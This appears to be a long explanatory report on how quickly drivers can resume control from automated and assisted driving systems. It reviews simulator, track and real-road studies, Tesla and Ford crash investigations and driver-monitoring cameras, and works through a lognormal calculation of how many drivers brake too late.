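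### Drivers who are in no hurry

Most takeovers need not be emergencies. A car that can drive itself only on motorways must return control to its driver whenever it leaves one, and it can predict minutes in advance when that will happen. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) therefore measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency.

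Twenty-six drivers sat in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), once while watching the system and once while reading. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a symbol asked them to take control or to hand it back. The instructions were to comply only when they felt safe doing so. The full results are in Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis:

| | Median | Shortest | Longest |
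|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the system | 4.57 s | 1.98 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading | 6.06 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time, partly because drivers had to put the magazine down. But the longest time came from a driver with nothing to read, who surely could have taken over sooner but saw no reason to.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by borrowing a distinction from research on ordinary braking between how fast people can respond and how fast they are motivated to respond. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel. When a stranded lorry is five seconds ahead, they skip these steps. This would also explain why drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer in the within-study analysis.

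Short budgets also shorten the measured times by excluding the slowest drivers. If the car hits the obstacle after five seconds, the experiment can't record a takeover time of six. The average then covers only the remaining drivers, who are faster than the group as a whole.

Drivers seem to use only a little of any extra time they get. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds and 3.47 seconds with a budget of 11. Drivers took 1.4 seconds longer with the larger budget, but they had 7.5 seconds left after their first input instead of 0.9. With a budget of 15 seconds, the mean fell slightly to 3.08 seconds.

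Times measured without pressure and times measured in emergencies are not interchangeable. The 26 seconds, measured without pressure, do not show that anyone needs that long to brake for a lorry. But a manufacturer would also be wrong to plan a routine exit around emergency times. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a lead time of seven seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. These reactions may be acceptable when they avoid a crash, but in a routine exit they create a hazard for other road users.

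### Why one time budget does not suit everyone

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most drivers take over quickly and a minority take much longer. If nine drivers need two seconds and a tenth needs twelve, the average is three seconds, but allowing drivers three seconds would leave the tenth nine seconds short. Liang and colleagues conclude that designers who work from averages risk leaving slower drivers too little time for an evasive manoeuvre.

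The experiments they compare also disagree on the right budget, recommending anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but the 2013 study that helped establish it also found that drivers had low situation awareness with that budget, meaning they knew too little about what was around them and what would happen next. Another experiment found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

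Liang and colleagues therefore want the time budget to adapt to the driver and the situation. The car would predict the takeover time, add a buffer, and issue the request that far ahead of the hazard. In the studies they compare, the takeover time averaged only 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget was 6 seconds longer. More than two thirds of the recommended time was thus for what happens after the driver's first input, or for drivers slower than average. These recommendations rest on different criteria, from collisions to personal preference, so the 6 seconds are a rough guide at best.

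An adaptive budget is a good idea in principle, but the car may not be able to predict the takeover time correctly or detect the hazard early enough. Sensors can detect whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, but methods for measuring whether the driver is paying attention to the road are still at an early stage. And if the car detects an obstacle only six seconds ahead, it can't give a distracted driver ten seconds. A fixed minimum, such as the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, is cruder but easier to test and enforce. The two could also work together, with a legal minimum for everyone and extra time for a driver who is holding a phone.

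Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, peak, and then slowly get worse. A driver who gets a request long before any hazard is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Very early requests also interrupt people for longer than necessary.

The curve is a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured. Its "outcome" combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and Liang and colleagues expect safety to remain high beyond the peak. Some evidence also favors longer budgets. In one experiment, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The false-alarm problem is a reason to explain to drivers why a request has come, but a weak reason to give them less time, at least when budgets are measured in seconds, as they would be in most systems.

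### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Participants cannot be injured in a simulated crash, so they may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show the direction of an effect, such as a phone making drivers slower, more reliably than the exact number of seconds drivers take.

Takeover times measured on real roads are often shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulated studies. But the drivers may have differed as much as the setting. In 2015 Google reported an average of 0.84 seconds on public roads for professional test drivers, whose job was to watch for failures. An owner reading behind the wheel is unlikely to react as quickly.

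Eriksson made a more direct comparison by repeating the unhurried experiment on English motorways. Twelve drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged while a safety driver sat beside them. The twelve received the same spoken requests as the simulator group. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 seconds in the simulator, and the longest were 15.4 and 25.8 seconds, respectively.

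Being on a real road may well make drivers faster, but this experiment can't show how much of the 1.5-second difference it explains, because the two groups also had different controls and training. In the simulator, drivers could switch off the automation only by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console. In the Tesla, they could press the brake, turn the wheel or push a lever beside it, all of which are probably quicker. The road group had also completed extra driver training for insurance purposes and had used driver-assistance systems before. Eriksson matched the groups by age, gender and driving experience, but this does not remove these differences.

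Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, describe similar findings from earlier studies, in which drivers responded faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. Many of these road studies use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden human drives a car that the participant believes is automated. Researchers can then study how Level 3 users behave without needing a Level 3 car.

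In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, thirty people each received four requests on public roads, after five or six minutes of automated driving. They were free to do other things, but they were already looking at the road ahead when 38 per cent of the requests came. Part of the advantage of real roads may come from people checking the traffic more often when their own safety depends on it. That would help Level 3 only as long as people keep checking, and a driver who has used the system for a year without incident may look up less.

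An early request seems to help on real roads too. *It's about time!* reports that when the request came before the conflict began, drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes forward in time, and could avoid the hazard about as well as people who had been driving manually. Earlier simulator studies had found much worse effects of automation. The difference is probably due to the timing of the request. A driver who gets an early request can put down the phone and take the wheel before the hazard appears, rather than having to do both while responding to it, as happens when the request and the hazard arrive together.

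Real cars do not always give drivers that much time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars by taking their systems beyond what they could handle and recording when the takeover requests came. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. The shortest of the 520 average times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, so a driver who relied on either car's request would almost certainly be too late to keep the car in the lane.

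### Scarce data from Level 3 cars, plentiful data from Level 2

The best evidence on Level 3 takeovers would come from ordinary owners of Level 3 cars, but there is very little of it. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) had 30 people new to the technology use Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system on sale in Germany, on a motorway. They studied acceptance, trust, usability and user experience, so the study provides little evidence of how many seconds such drivers need.

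Larger studies may have to wait, because carmakers are withdrawing these systems. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW decided to drop its Personal Pilot from the 7 Series in 2026, two years after introducing it. The system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. BMW's head of development said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026), which adds that Mercedes-Benz has made a similar decision.

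Level 2 cars are far more common, and researchers now have thousands of real takeovers from them. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each 20-second clip shows the road, the driver's inputs and the state of the automation. Many come from volunteers who had fitted their cars with openpilot, an add-on driving system, or with its recording equipment. These volunteers are probably more interested in automation than most drivers, but they were driving their own cars on their own trips.

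Wang and Zhou reviewed the clips by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For these cases they measured the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The danger often kept growing briefly after the driver took over, because the first touch of the brake pedal does not yet slow the car enough. A time budget that only just covers the takeover would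 leave no room for this delay.

These clips cannot provide a takeover time to compare with the 2.72 seconds. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to notice the problem without a request, and in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The recordings show when the driver's hand or foot moved, but not when the driver first noticed the problem.

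## Allowing for hazards that come without a warning

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first deliberate movement, which can make drivers look readier than they are. They may brake or steer before they understand the traffic around them. Many failures also come without a warning, so drivers have to notice the problem themselves.

### Acting before understanding

In a 2013 simulator study, drivers on average looked up about half a second after a takeover request, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked their mirrors after about 3 seconds. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites these figures but examines how long people must look at traffic before they can tell what is in it.

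In the experiment, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane at about 100 km/h. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. When the screen went black, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or equally fast. Some scenes are harder than others, so two groups watched clips that ended at the same moment but began at different times. Any difference between the groups came mainly from the viewing time.

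| What participants had to reproduce | Viewing time after which they no longer clearly improved |
|---|---|
| The lane each car was in | 3 s |
| The number of cars | 7 s |
| The cars' positions | 12 s |
| The cars' relative speeds | None found (still improving between 12 and 20 s) |

Participants glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on, so they seem to have located the cars first and tracked them afterwards. A person can see at a glance that a car is in the left lane, but has to watch it for a while to see whether it is catching up.

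The 20 seconds partly reflect how hard the test was. No car in the clips was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own, and a car approaching 50 km/h faster would surely be easier to spot. Participants also had to remember cars behind them that a driver can often ignore. On the other hand, the participants were aged 20 to 31, came from an engineering university, knew what the test would ask and didn't have to put down a book first. Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time drivers need, and they decline to recommend one lead time for all situations.

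Participants were also poor judges of their own readiness. Those who felt they had been given enough time did not reproduce the traffic significantly better than those who felt rushed. With about 30 people, the experiment could have missed a weak link between feeling ready and reproducing the traffic well, but it gives little support to a rule that lets overseers decide when they are ready.

People also need time to find a hazard that is not yet obvious. Lu and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving themselves. They also cite simulator studies by Merat and others (2014) and Desmond and others (1998), which suggest that drivers may need up to 20 or 40 seconds after taking over to fully stabilise their control of the car. Most takeover experiments would have stopped timing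 drivers long before that.

How much of this time counts depends on what the person has to do. If a lorry blocks every lane, the driver only has to see it and brake, but if one lane is free, the driver also needs to know whether another car is coming up in it. The same is true of stop buttons. If stopping an insulin pump might harm the patient, the nurse has to understand the patient's condition first, and her reaction time to an alarm is a poor measure of how long that takes.

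### Failures that give no signal

A silent failure is an automation error that comes without a warning. For example, a car loses track of the lane markings and drifts towards the verge while the dashboard still shows that it is steering. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses the term only for systems that are not working as intended, and not for systems with a known limitation, such as a car whose manual warns that it may not detect an object in its lane. This distinction could matter in court, but in both cases the driver gets no alert when the hazard arises.

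In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied how drivers respond when automated steering fails without warning. Response times depended on the severity of the failure and the driver's mental workload, and varied between drivers and from one occasion to the next. A model based on these results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. A mild failure is not necessarily safer than a severe one, because although the car takes longer to leave its lane, the driver will probably also take longer to notice.

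### Watching an obstacle and still hitting it

A driver who is looking at the road may still fail to respond to an obstacle on it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) at Volvo Cars tested this on a track with 106 drivers in three experiments. Of the 76 drivers in two of the experiments, 21 (28 per cent) hit an obstacle while looking at it.

In these two experiments, which Pipkorn and colleagues describe in detail, participants supervised a Volvo that appeared to be automated but was controlled by a safety driver in the back. It followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told participants to watch the road constantly and to intervene when necessary, such as for an object in the lane. Sixty of the 76 participants received these instructions in classroom training, and the rest read them. Anyone who looked away too long or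 too often got a reminder.

Then the Volvo came over a crest, and the obstacle, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, came into view 11 seconds ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the obstacle was about three seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Once the obstacle reappeared, a driver had about 1.8 seconds to start braking hard (8 m/s²), or slightly longer to start steering around it.

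All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds before reaching the obstacle. Most had also shown surprise, typically about 7.5 seconds before reaching it. Yet a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered and none braked.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. When questioned afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, even though the researchers had told them that it might not. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on how an object grows in the driver's field of view as the car approaches it. Drivers who expect to brake for themselves act when the object grows faster than it should, while those who expect the car to brake tolerate more growth,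 because the approach looks the same whether or not the car is about to brake. In an earlier study they cite, when adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the car in front, failed without warning, drivers responded later than those using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

Participants' trust ratings fit this account. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, while none of the 26 with low trust crashed. The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for the typical high-trust driver. However, participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an inflatable car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the automation. Inattention may also have contributed,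 because 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They were watching the road at the end, but may have known less about what the car could do.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it, and those who had to hold the wheel did not steer any earlier.

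These results make the time needed harder to estimate. Two more seconds would help a driver who is slow to find the brake, but a driver who is waiting for the car to brake may just wait two seconds longer. An estimate for silent failures therefore needs to include the share of people who act too late or not at all, as well as the response times of those who do act.

### Visible hazards in Tesla crashes

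The same pattern appears in real crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after a series of collisions with emergency vehicles. In 2022 it reported that in the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicle an average of eight seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022). Many had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla requires. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash, too late for the driver to do anything useful.

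The final analysis was much larger. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the crash was unrelated to it, or the circumstances remained unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators studied 143 of these 211 in detail and could work out for 109 how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

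| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 100 km/h, a hazard that becomes visible five seconds ahead leaves about 3.3 seconds before the driver must brake hard. This is longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so most drivers in the top two rows probably had enough time. It is less clear whether drivers in the third row did, since two seconds of visibility would leave only 0.3 seconds. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA examined what drivers did, the driver braked less than one second before impact or not at all.

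This sample doesn't measure how often drivers miss a hazard, because it leaves out anyone who saw a stopped lorry and braked in time. It also over-represents severe crashes, because Tesla learns of crashes mainly when airbags or similar equipment deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Still, the figures show that in most of these crashes the driver had time to act, or at least to slow down.

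Some drivers apparently switched off part of the system without knowing it. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autopilot's steering but left its speed control running. In the detailed analysis, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which this seemed to have happened by accident, 43 of them within five seconds of the steering being cancelled. Because the car still held its speed, it may have felt as if Autopilot were still driving. Researchers call this mode confusion, and *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes it as a common problem with Level 2 systems.

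### Where the inquiries stand

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot to strengthen the system's controls against misuse. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This gap resembles the expectation mismatch that Victor and colleagues had found on the test track.

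NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. It knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When its testers covered the driver-facing camera, they could find no difference in when the warnings began with the old and new software. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion yet.

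Two further inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that drivers must still supervise. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report republished in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light at a junction and hit another vehicle. This failure is difficult to supervise because, although the driver can see the red light from far away, the first sign of trouble is that the car isn't slowing down, and by then the junction may be only a second or two ahead.

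The other inquiry covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. The Chinese technology site 快科技 describes it in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). In July 2026 the inquiry was at the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. One question is why Tesla changed the alert for degraded FSD performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its sound. A driver looking out of the side window could easily miss a silent yellow symbol and so get no warning of the failure.

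Reports of deaths have continued. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more cases in federal records in November. "Engaged" does not mean the system caused the crash, and heavy redactions make it hard for outsiders to learn what went wrong.

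Tesla's Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin in September 2026, has no permanently attached brake pedal or steering wheel, so passengers have no pedal to brake with. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

### Whether driver-monitoring cameras help

A driver-monitoring camera tracks the driver's eyes or head and triggers an alert when the driver looks away for too long. It can catch someone like the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, who was watching television on her phone. But it can be easy to avoid an alert without paying attention, as two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise, a Level 2 mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

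*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h hit a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at 117 km/h in a roadworks zone with a limit of 72 km/h. Neither the drivers nor the Fords' automated systems braked or steered to avoid the collision. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had adequate opportunity to spot the hazard and start to avoid it, although alcohol had impaired the Philadelphia driver. In each case, a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the obstacle, much as the lead car did on the Volvo track.

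Ford's camera system reset its timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road. A driver could therefore repeatedly look at the navigation screen for a few seconds and glance up without triggering an alert. The San Antonio driver's glances at the road were too brief for him to detect the stationary car. The system also could not distinguish drivers watching the road from those looking at a phone held in their line of sight. The NTSB wants Ford to count short distractions over a longer period and to detect phones held in that position.

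A camera that did all this would keep more drivers watching the road, but might not make them respond sooner. In the Volvo experiments, a researcher watched each participant and triggered reminders by a fixed rule, much as a good camera system would. Victor and colleagues found that the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 people still crashed.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, supports the same conclusion. It found that drivers first braked or steered significantly later in response to hazards such as pedestrians at Level 2 than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision. How soon they first looked at a hazard differed in only one isolated case, which may have been due to chance. The delay therefore seems to arise after the driver has seen the hazard, so a camera that measures where the eyes point may not detect it.

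Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras and others in which monitoring helped with a different kind of failure, where the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers intervened more successfully if the system made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to watch the road. Holding the wheel may help more with a drift, which a driver can correct with a small movement, than with an obstacle ahead.

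### Drivers who intervene early

Most people in these experiments did step in. On the Volvo track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, including 25 who reported high trust in the car. Many of the Level 2 drivers in Wang and Zhou's recordings also acted before the automation switched off. Drivers who can see a hazard coming don't always wait for a request. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment in which the obstacle became visible three seconds before the takeover request, so participants could take over early. They left such studies out of their averages because nobody could tell whether drivers were reacting to the obstacle or to the request. Their averages therefore omit some evidence of how well people anticipate hazards.

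Drivers also become more cautious when they can see a risk. Participants in the simulator study *How Can I Trust You?* trusted the automation much less during a high-risk drive than during a low-risk one. If lower trust leads to earlier action, as the Volvo results suggest, people may supervise best in conditions that look dangerous, such as heavy rain. That caution would do little to help on a clear day when the vehicle in front hides a stationary car.

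The road data cannot show how often a supervising driver misses a silent failure, because NHTSA's sample contains crashes but no near misses, and Wang and Zhou kept only clips in which the driver took over. To calculate a rate, researchers have to count everyone who faced the failure, as Victor and colleagues did. Their 28 per cent comes from one staged event on a track with no other traffic, so it would be unwise to apply the exact figure to other roads, let alone to hospitals or control rooms. But an employer who assumes that its overseers never miss a silent failure needs evidence from a similar test.

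## Calculating whether a person can act in time

Finding out whether people can act before the deadline takes five steps:

1. Fix the hazard and the human action that would prevent the harm, such as braking for a lorry that blocks the road.
2. Find the first sign or warning that the person could use, and count the time budget from there.
3. Subtract the stop latency, which gives the deadline for action.
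4. Choose a distribution of human times, preferably from a test that resembles the real task.
5. Calculate the share of people who need longer than the deadline.

The first usable sign can come long after the person first sees the hazard. If a car is about to run a red light, the time budget starts when the driver could notice that the car isn't slowing down, not when the light comes into view.

### A worked example

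A car is driving itself at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a stationary lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead, 5 seconds away. The car immediately sounds a takeover request but keeps its speed. The lorry blocks the road, so the driver has to brake. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 metres to stop. That leaves 93.75 metres, which the car covers in 3.125 seconds, so the driver must start braking within that time.

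Suppose that takeover times have a mean (m) of 3 seconds and a standard deviation (s), a measure of how widely they vary, of 1.5 seconds. Because takeover times are right-skewed, a lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. The mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of those logarithms are:

*σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)*

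*μ = ln(m) − σ²/2*

Here σ² = ln(1.25) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472 and μ = 0.987. For a deadline of d seconds:

*share too late = 1 − Φ((ln(d) − μ)/σ)*

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In Excel, the whole formula is 1 − LOGNORM.DIST(3.125, 0.987, 0.472, TRUE). The result is 0.37, so about 37 per cent of drivers brake too late to stop, although the mean is slightly under the deadline and well under the 5-second time budget.

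Late braking still makes the crash less severe. A driver who brakes after 3.5 seconds hits the lorry at about 48 km/h, and one who brakes after 4 seconds hits it at about 74 km/h. About 9 per cent of drivers need more than 5 seconds and hit it at full speed.

### Where the spread comes from

The standard deviation in the example is half the mean, which is close to what researchers have measured. Across the 28 combinations of drivers and conditions that Liang and colleagues list from three studies, the standard deviation ranges from 26 to 61 per cent of the mean and averages 44 per cent.

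*Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020) reports a slightly wider spread for a hazard like the lorry. Drivers in an advanced simulator answered trivia questions on a tablet until a request to take over came 3, 6 or 9 seconds before an event. For a stopped car that had just come into view, the mean was 2.34 seconds and the standard deviation was 1.27 seconds, or 54 per cent of the mean. With these figures and the 3.125-second deadline, about 21 per cent of drivers would be too late.

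The same data can be used to check the lognormal shape. Dinparastdjadid found that 85 per cent of drivers had responded to the stopped car within 3.72 seconds. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts that point at 3.5 seconds, so it slightly underestimates how long the slower drivers took. Zhang and colleagues also found that a lognormal curve fitted takeover times better than a bell curve, but they used group averages rather than individual drivers' times. A bell curve would be a poor choice here because, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, it implies that 2 per cent of drivers respond before the request.

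### Ten seconds of notice

If the request instead comes 10 seconds ahead, when the lorry is 300 metres away, the deadline is 8.125 seconds and the same distribution gives a share of about 1 per cent.

This estimate is optimistic, because people respond more slowly when they have more time. Adding the 1.35 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found for larger time budgets raises the mean from 3 to 4.35 seconds. If the standard deviation stayed at 1.5 seconds, 2 per cent of drivers would be too late. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard deviation tends to rise with the mean (correlation 0.82). If the standard deviation remained half the mean, about 6 per cent of drivers would be too late.

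Six per cent could be too high, since some of the slower drivers are only taking their time and would hurry if they saw the lorry getting close. The 1.35 seconds is an average over many pairs of time budgets, and few of those pairs were exactly 5 and 10 seconds.

The result for 10 seconds also depends much more on the choice of spread. The table keeps the mean at 3 seconds and varies the standard deviation over the range in Liang and colleagues' list:

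| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Too late with 5 s of notice | Too late with 10 s of notice |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 39% | less than 0.01% |
| 44% | 38% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.9% |
| 61% | 36% | 2% |

With 5 seconds of notice, the deadline is close to the mean response time, so the result depends heavily on the mean and hardly at all on the spread. If the mean were 2.5 seconds, 24 per cent of drivers would respond too late, and if it were 3.5 seconds, 50 per cent would. With 10 seconds of notice, the result depends on the slowest few drivers, and an experiment with 30 participants provides almost no information about them.

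The analyst has to make a separate allowance for people who never respond:

*total share too late = n + (1 − n) × share too late*

Here n is the share of people who never respond. If 2 per cent of drivers are asleep, the 1 per cent in the example rises to about 3 per cent. For silent failures, n may be far larger.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in this calculation make people seem faster than they are or the deadline seem later than it is. The table shows how to recognise each mistake and how it changes the example.

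| Error | How it shows | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the mean | There is an average but no spread | Drivers seem to have 0.125 s to spare, though 37% are too late |
| Ignoring stop latency | The deadline is the moment of the collision | 9% seem too late instead of 37% |
| Counting hands on the wheel as control | Timing ends before the driver steers or brakes | 4% seem too late, if hands reach the wheel after 1.5 s on average |
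| Testing people who expect the event | Each participant takes over several times | 37% should be 61%, if a first takeover takes 1 s longer |
| Starting the clock too early | The budget starts when the hazard is in range, although the alarm comes later | 37% should be 52%, if the alarm comes 0.5 s late |
| Reusing urgent times for long notice | The mean is the same for 5 and 10 s | 1% should be up to 6% |
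| Leaving out people who never respond | There are fewer recorded times than requests | 1% should be 3%, if 2% never respond |

An average can also hide who benefits from an improvement. Dinparastdjadid imagines a new display that cuts the mean takeover time from six seconds to four when drivers have five. If every driver became two seconds faster, 99 per cent would respond in time. But if the display mostly helped people who were already quick, a quarter of drivers could still be too late. In the simulator, how much there was to look at, the timing of the request and the type of event each affected slower drivers differently from the typical driver. The journal version of this work, *Designing for the Extremes* (DinparastDjadid, Lee and colleagues, 2021), therefore recommends judging such systems by the upper part of the distribution, for example the 85th percentile. That is better than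 using the mean, but it still leaves out the slowest 15 per cent.

Published data may leave out some of the slowest people. Dinparastdjadid removed 116 of 764 responses, including any that took longer than 12 seconds. This may be reasonable for comparing conditions, but anyone calculating how many people respond too late should include the slow responses.

Participants in experiments are also less tired than many real users. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (de Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) reports that the typical takeover experiment involved 36 minutes of driving, including practice. Few people get drowsy in that time. The paper also reports that 93 per cent of the takeover times collected by Zhang and colleagues followed a request, whereas in a study of about 160,000 disengagements of self-driving test cars, people started three quarters without being asked.

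Emergency braking in the example takes 1.875 seconds of the time budget, but steering around an obstacle can take longer. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, 57 drivers had to change lanes to pass a collision scene. The results were best when about 5 to 6 seconds remained after the first input, though some of that time was for comfort. An experiment cited by Liang and colleagues found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a chosen rate. If the driver in the example needed 4 seconds to steer around the lorry, the deadline would be one second after the request, and 98 per cent of drivers would miss it.

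### What to do when too many people are late

The acceptable share of people who fail to act in time depends on how often the hazard occurs and how bad the harm is. If each of 100,000 cars meets one such lorry a year, a failure rate of 1 per cent means 1,000 collisions a year. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, offers a rough benchmark. One of its classes covers hazards in which at least 90 per cent of drivers or other people in traffic can usually avoid harm, as quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. The example's 63 per cent is well below that. Reaching 90 per cent would not by itself make a system acceptable, because the standard also considers how severe the harm is and how often people are exposed to it.

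Warning people earlier would give them more time to act and leave the decision with them. For 90 per cent of drivers to brake in time, the request would have to come 6.8 seconds ahead, when the lorry is about 200 metres away. For 99 per cent, it would have to come about 10 seconds ahead, or nearly 14 if longer notice slows people down as much as in the 6 per cent estimate. de Winter and colleagues doubt that sensors can reliably see far enough for this, but say that 20 seconds or more would be possible for roadworks and other events already on the car's map.

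Slowing the system down helps because the car takes longer to reach the hazard and less time to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with the lorry still coming into view at 150 metres, the deadline is 6.25 seconds and only 4 per cent of drivers are too late. But everyone then travels more slowly all the time for the sake of a rare event. A car can avoid most of this delay by slowing down only when it requests help. If it braked gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, the driver at 30 m/s would have 5 seconds to start braking hard, instead of 3.125, and the share of drivers who are too late would fall from 37 to 9 per cent.

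To give a 7-second warning at 120 km/h, a car must detect an object 233 metres ahead. De Winter and colleagues argue that a car able to do this should also be able to brake or steer by itself, which raises the question of why it should wait for the driver. An automatic stop is the best choice when the system can detect the hazard reliably and stopping is safe. It can't help with a hazard the system fails to detect, and a false alarm could stop a car in fast traffic.

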